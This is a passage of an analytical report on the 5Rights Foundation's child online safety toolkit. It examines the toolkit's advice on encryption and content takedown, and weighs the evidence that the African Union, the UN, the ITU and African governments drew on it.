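The toolkit's guidance on weighing children's rights is better than its slogan. The UN committee tells states to consider all of a child's rights when they judge the child's best interests, and to be open about how they weighed them. In a passage on encryption that 5Rights reprints in area 3, the committee says states should consider ways to detect and report abuse in encrypted services, but that these measures "must be strictly limited according to the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality". 5Rights also says that governments must assess how AI designed to protect children affects all of their rights, including privacy.

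Officials can apply that test to an actual proposal by asking whether a law permits the scanning, how many innocent messages it would expose, and whether a narrower measure would work, such as stopping unknown adults from contacting children. They would then be debating the same questions, even if some still disagree about the answers.

5Rights' later work still treats encryption as a source of risk. *Enforcing the Online Safety Act for children* (2024), a 5Rights Foundation paper by a coalition of children's organisations, lists encryption, livestreaming and anonymity among the features that pose particular risk. The coalition wants companies to consider such features when they assess a service, which falls short of asking for a ban.

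### Removing and blocking content

Step 4a, notice and takedown, raises a more serious problem. Under it, government bodies work with experts, police and industry on rules for removing "illegal and harmful" content once someone reports it. New laws would allow local internet providers to block a service that hosts such content if it fails to remove what was reported or keeps breaking child safety rules.

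The word "harmful" extends the step to legal material. In a checklist, officials answer whether their law defines content that is harmful but not illegal, and whether it requires internet providers, social media, streaming and cloud services to remove it. The equivalent measure in WeProtect Global Alliance's Model National Response, *Takedown procedures and reporting*, covers only child sexual abuse material, which internet providers block when it is hosted in another country and has not been removed there.

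The Open Rights Group (2020), a British digital rights organisation, had already criticised similar practices and plans in the UK. It objected that internet providers blocked sites without independent legal authorisation, and that the government wanted "harmful" content removed while also promising to protect free expression. These objections also apply to 4a. The model text requires no court order, gives the publisher no right of appeal, and does not deal with the lawful pages that disappear when a provider blocks a whole host.

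5Rights can reply that some legal material, such as posts that encourage self-harm, does real damage to children, and that blocking comes only after a host has ignored a notice or repeatedly broken the rules. In step 2a, it also provides a safeguard by placing notice and takedown within criminal law, which governments must write in light of all children's rights, including expression and participation.

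That safeguard is too general for such a power. In a country that already censors the internet, officials could label information on sexuality or political protest as harmful to children and use 4a to block it, including for teenagers. Britain has stronger protection because its 2023 online safety legislation requires a court order to make access providers withdraw their services from a company that breaks the rules, according to the UK government's *Voluntary guidance for internet infrastructure providers*. A government adopting 4a would do well to add a similar requirement, limit blocking to illegal material and give publishers an appeal. For legal but harmful content, the design duties in area 5 are a better tool, because a company can stop recommending a post to children without removing it for everyone.

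### Where the toolkit fits now

5Rights continues the toolkit's work most clearly in Africa. It works with the African Union, national regulators and local organisations to turn the child online safety policy the Union adopted in 2024 into enforceable protections. At a forum in Lagos, its trustee Dorothy Gordon urged Nigerian policymakers to implement their commitments. 5Rights and its partners also brought children from across the continent to Kigali for a summit on AI. Kenyan children who tried AI image generators had noticed that the pictures repeated stereotypes and looked nothing like their own lives.

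Europe has different needs because governments there already have many of the laws that the toolkit recommends. Policymakers are now dealing with the details and enforcement of those laws, which increasingly involve AI. For example, a July 2026 report from a special panel of the European Commission lists AI companions among the systems that pose risks to minors. The AI code is more useful for such questions than the toolkit's guidance on setting up a steering committee.

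The "Global Policy Handbook" that Safe Online still mentions is almost certainly the toolkit under its working title, so a second guide for governments does not seem to be coming.

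## Which countries and international bodies have used it?

The African Union (AU) is the only body known to have cited the toolkit in a policy, and it also copied much of the toolkit's wording. 5Rights says the toolkit was also used in a campaign across 30 countries and in a UN resolution, but there is no independent confirmation of either. No national policy is known to credit the toolkit. Rwanda's does not count, because the government adopted it almost three years before the toolkit came out.

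The strongest evidence that a country or international body used the toolkit is an acknowledgement in its policy or from the people who wrote the policy. A claim made only by 5Rights or its funder is weaker, because both have an interest in the toolkit's success. Similarity between a policy and the toolkit is the weakest evidence, since many child safety policies draw on the same UN documents.

### The African Union policy

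At the toolkit's launch in May 2022, African Union (AU) commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid said she wanted policymakers to "have something in hand to guide them", according to the 5Rights Foundation. Four months later, Kidron wrote that the AU was already using the toolkit to build a policy framework for the continent.

AU representatives and experts developed the African Union (AU) policy on child online safety, and 5Rights used the toolkit to contribute, according to 5Rights Foundation's *African Union pioneers child safety in digital policy*. African ICT ministers approved the policy in Addis Ababa in November 2023. The AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted it in February 2024. It is unclear how much of the text 5Rights wrote.

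Abou-Zeid expressed thanks for the help of both 5Rights and the toolkit in a statement that appears in 5Rights Foundation's *Africa leads as first region to adopt child online safety policy*. The AU mentioned neither 5Rights nor the toolkit that May in its own short announcement (African Union, 2024) or in its press release about Abou-Zeid's speech in Paris, *Empowering Africa's Digital Generation* (African Union, 2024).

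The policy itself is better evidence. In a footnote to its implementation plan, the African Union (2024) refers regional and national officials to the toolkit for help in writing more detailed policies. The AU does not acknowledge that its own goals come from the toolkit, but a comparison of the two texts leaves little doubt that they do.

The AU has ten goals, which cover the same ten areas as the toolkit, in the same order. Its goals on personal data, response systems, training and education match the toolkit's objectives word for word. The goal on response systems repeats the toolkit's phrase "child exploitation and abuse (CSEA)", which mistakenly omits the word "sexual". The AU's only change to the objective on law was to replace "domestic" with "continental, regional and national". For public awareness, it kept the first sentence of the toolkit's objective and dropped the second, in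 which the 5Rights Foundation promised separate programmes for different audiences.

The first goal calls for "a stakeholder group of experts to cover all areas" of the policy, a phrase that 5Rights had already reused from its Rwandan draft. The AU's policy also praises Rwanda's policy and five-year plan as an example for other countries, so 5Rights' earlier work may have influenced the AU directly as well as through the toolkit.

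The AU also kept the names and order of the toolkit's five considerations, but changed how they work. 5Rights wants officials to apply all five to every decision and to make the benefits of technology for children their main aim. The AU treats them more like stages. Governments deal with harms first, and "after addressing harms" it is safe to give more children access. Child-centred design comes later still, to prepare for future technology. The AU probably did not intend a strict sequence, because elsewhere in the policy it calls cheaper data and devices critical. A strict sequence would be a poor plan, because no country has ever finished addressing harms, and safer design is one of the main ways to reduce them. It would also delay access in a region where, by the AU's own estimate, only 40% of people aged 15 to 24 can get online.

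### What the AU added and dropped

The toolkit has 56 steps for a national government. The AU's implementation plan has 20 actions, most of them for the African Union Commission, which runs the AU's daily work. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Toolkit | AU implementation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A lead ministry and a national steering committee | A continental steering committee that meets at least quarterly |
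| Companies | Mandatory minimum standards, written by the lead ministry | A common legal framework for Africa, with independent supervisors |
| Company data | Frameworks for sharing data with researchers | A legal requirement to give researchers access |
| Automated decisions | Limits on decisions that affect children | No such limits |
| Targeting and recommendations | Limits on commercial tracking, and rules for recommender systems | No specific action |
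| Schools | A child protection lead in every school | Teaching materials and a programme for the standard curriculum |
| Harmful content | Removal after a report, with powers to block | No specific action |

The common legal framework is the most ambitious addition. It would cover every digital product that children are likely to use and protect their data by default. Companies would have to assess the 4Cs of online risk, check ages where necessary and meet the highest available international standards. The requirement to give researchers access to data is firmer than the toolkit's advice.

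The AU left out limits on automated decisions, but it plans a training course for regulators that includes a "four-step model" for overseeing AI in line with children's rights. This model is almost certainly the process that 5Rights set out in its 2022 report *Shedding Light on AI*, so the charity influenced the policy through more than the toolkit.

The AU plan leaves out notice and takedown, so governments that want to censor the internet cannot cite it as a reason to block lawful material. But it also gives no procedure for removing images of child abuse quickly, beyond stronger criminal law and reporting hotlines.

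The AU handled children's participation better than 5Rights did in the toolkit's model text, which limits stakeholders to carrying out the policy. The AU's stakeholder group has no decision-making power either, but the AU's plan calls for child participation in all activities. The AU also urges governments to involve children, including those who lack access to technology, when they develop laws and policies.

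The AU also made additions that tie the policy to African institutions. It relies on the African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child as well as the UN Convention, and plans an African research fund and an awareness campaign around Africa Safer Internet Day. New hotlines would pair with established ones in other countries for support.

The AU's policy does not bind member states, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. The AU designed the policy to "assist" member states, and "encourages", "urges" and "exhorts" them to act.

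The plan also has few commitments that anyone could check, and it is far less specific than Rwanda's five-year plan. Its only date is 2023, for a ministerial declaration and launch event, but the Executive Council adopted the policy after that year had ended. The plan has no budget, and the steering committee is to set priorities, find money and choose performance indicators at its first in-person meeting.

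### The campaign in 30 countries

In September 2022, Kidron wrote that the ITU was using the toolkit "in an education campaign across 30 countries". She did not name the countries or describe the campaign. Her article appeared on the website of the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up, but with a notice that the views were not necessarily theirs.

The ITU does not seem to have confirmed the campaign. Two days after the date on Kidron's article, the ITU (2022) announced a course on online child protection for parents and teachers. The course could have been part of the campaign she meant, but that is doubtful because 5Rights wrote the toolkit for policymakers.

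Later records show the ITU promoting its own guidelines. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the ITU helped present translated guidelines in Malta, trained people in the Maldives to teach educators, and worked on national frameworks in the Bahamas and Suriname. At a meeting of the ITU's working group on child protection that February, 5Rights presented a list of important international documents. Its slides, *Protecting Children's Rights in the Digital Environment* (2025), include the AU policy, the ITU's guidelines for industry and the British code, but not its own toolkit.

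The omission does not disprove Kidron's statement, because the list was mainly of standards and agreements and the campaign could have ended by then. But 5Rights would have had good reason to mention a 30-country campaign to the organisation that ran it. Only 5Rights has reported this use of the toolkit.

### The UN resolution

Leanda Barrington-Leach, who became 5Rights' executive director after the launch, told Safe Online that the toolkit's "footprint can be seen" in the latest UN General Assembly resolution on children. She almost certainly meant resolution 78/187, which the Assembly adopted in December 2023. The United Nations reported that one of the Assembly's committees had already approved the text by consensus.

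The UN General Assembly's resolution *Rights of the child* (2023) covers children's rights generally, and much of it is about the digital environment. It refers to General comment No. 25 and the WeProtect Global Alliance, but not to 5Rights or the toolkit.

Some passages resemble the toolkit, but they could have come from earlier sources. The Assembly names the 4Cs, which come from European researchers. It wants companies to assess how their products affect children's rights, which the UN committee had already asked for in General comment No. 25. It also calls for industry codes with the highest standards of ethics, privacy and safety in the "design, engineering, development, operation, distribution and marketing" of technology. Area 5 of the toolkit quotes the same list from the general comment, so diplomats could have taken it directly from the comment.

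The committee had told states to require both the codes and published assessments, but the General Assembly also weakened this. It only "encourages States to urge" companies on the codes, and it asks states to encourage the assessments without asking companies to publish them. Another paragraph is firmer and calls for legal measures that make technology companies respect children's rights. Even so, General Assembly resolutions like this one are recommendations, which states can ignore.

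5Rights campaigned for the resolution. 5Rights Foundation's *World governments adopt UN resolution on children's rights online* describes "extensive engagement", including work to unite children's rights organisations behind a joint position. That lobbying may well have affected the resolution's text. But at the time, 5Rights presented the toolkit as a guide for governments implementing the resolution, and did not describe it as a source. So although the resolution resembles the toolkit, there is no documented link between them.

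### National policies

The toolkit was written for governments, so the lack of a known national example matters more than a doubtful claim about the UN. Barrington-Leach cited the UN resolution and the AU policy as examples of the toolkit's influence but did not name a country. Officials may have used the checklists without saying so, and a policy that credits the toolkit could still turn up, perhaps in Ghana, Cambodia or Brazil, where 5Rights held consultations. Ghana's 2020 cybersecurity law is not such a case, because it came before the toolkit, which uses it as an example.

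Zimbabwe, another country 5Rights consulted, has the most recent policy. Its cabinet has approved a National Online Child Protection Policy for 2026–2030, covering sexual exploitation, cyberbullying, harmful content and privacy, according to Zimbabwe Now's *New Policy Targets Online Risks Facing Children*. The approval came by early June, when Vambe (2026) discussed it in *Zimbabwe's Child Online Safety Moment and Why It Matters Beyond 2030*.

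Zimbabwe had started work before the toolkit was published. A draft was already waiting for cabinet approval around the end of 2021, according to *New Data Protection Act strengthens protection of women and children*, an article by the Spotlight Initiative, a joint EU and UN programme against violence. Officials then had more than four years to revise the draft and could have used the toolkit. UNICEF is one possible connection, because its Zimbabwe office helped 5Rights with its focus groups and UNICEF also supported the government's talks with technology companies in 2021. The toolkit could plausibly have influenced the revisions, but there is no documented link.

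Zambia launched a child online protection strategy for 2025–2029 after the African Union had adopted its policy. According to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia launches child online protection strategy*, the government worked with its communications regulator, UNICEF, police, prosecutors, a children's helpline and several unnamed partners. The article does not name 5Rights as a partner.

Governments can also use other templates. Bhutan, for example, adapted the ITU's advice in its *Guidelines for Policy-Makers on Child Online Protection (Localized for Bhutan)* (2023). A policy with a steering committee, a hotline and school lessons could come from the ITU, WeProtect or UNICEF as easily as from 5Rights. Copied wording, such as the slip the AU repeated, is much stronger evidence that a policy drew on the toolkit than shared topics are.

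### From policy to law in Africa

The AU policy has little force without national laws, and campaigners have pressed governments to pass them. In 2026, CIPESA argued that child protection in Africa must move from policy to practice.

A separate AU project, the Model Law on Child Online Safety, could make that easier by giving member states a text to adapt for their own legislation. Ministers responsible for children's affairs, social development, labour and employment endorsed it at a meeting on 30–31 July 2026, according to ChildFund's *African ministers endorse landmark African Union model law on child online safety* (2026). At the time, it still had to go to the Executive Council and then to the heads of state and government for adoption. After adoption, national parliaments would still have to turn it into binding law.

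The model law is meant to make national laws on online child sexual exploitation and other violence more consistent, help police and courts cooperate across borders, and hold technology companies more accountable. ChildFund, an international children's charity, says it advised the AU Commission on the text for two years alongside the African Child Policy Forum. It does not mention 5Rights, the toolkit or the 2024 policy.

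ChildFund was publicising its own work, so it might not have mentioned a contribution from 5Rights. The AU's 2024 plan had also promised a common legal framework, which the model law may partly provide. But ChildFund's summary focuses more on abuse and violence than on product design, and the ministers who endorsed the model law were not the ICT ministers who had approved the policy. Showing a link to the toolkit would require better evidence, such as shared wording or a statement from the drafters.

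### Evidence of effects

Even where use of the toolkit is documented, the evidence shows only that it changed a document. 5Rights, Safe Online and the AU describe meetings, goals and commitments in their accounts of the AU policy, but give no figures for children's safety before and after its adoption. Olubusayo Akinola, who heads the AU Commission's division for social welfare and crime prevention, said the success of the model law and related commitments would depend on whether governments turned them into laws and action that brought "tangible improvements in the lives of children".

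The AU policy contains figures that researchers could use for comparison. In a 2016 South African study of children aged 9 to 17, 51.2% said they had seen sexual images online in the past year, and 41.2% had ever been in contact online with someone they had never met in person. Of the children who had first met someone online, 54% later met that person face to face.

Repeating the survey would show whether these experiences had become more or less common, but not whether the AU policy was responsible, because many more children now have phones and the apps they use have changed. Researchers could learn more by comparing countries that put the policy into law with similar countries that did not, asking the same questions before and after. The AU's planned research fund could pay for such a study, but researchers would have to collect the first answers before the new laws took effect.
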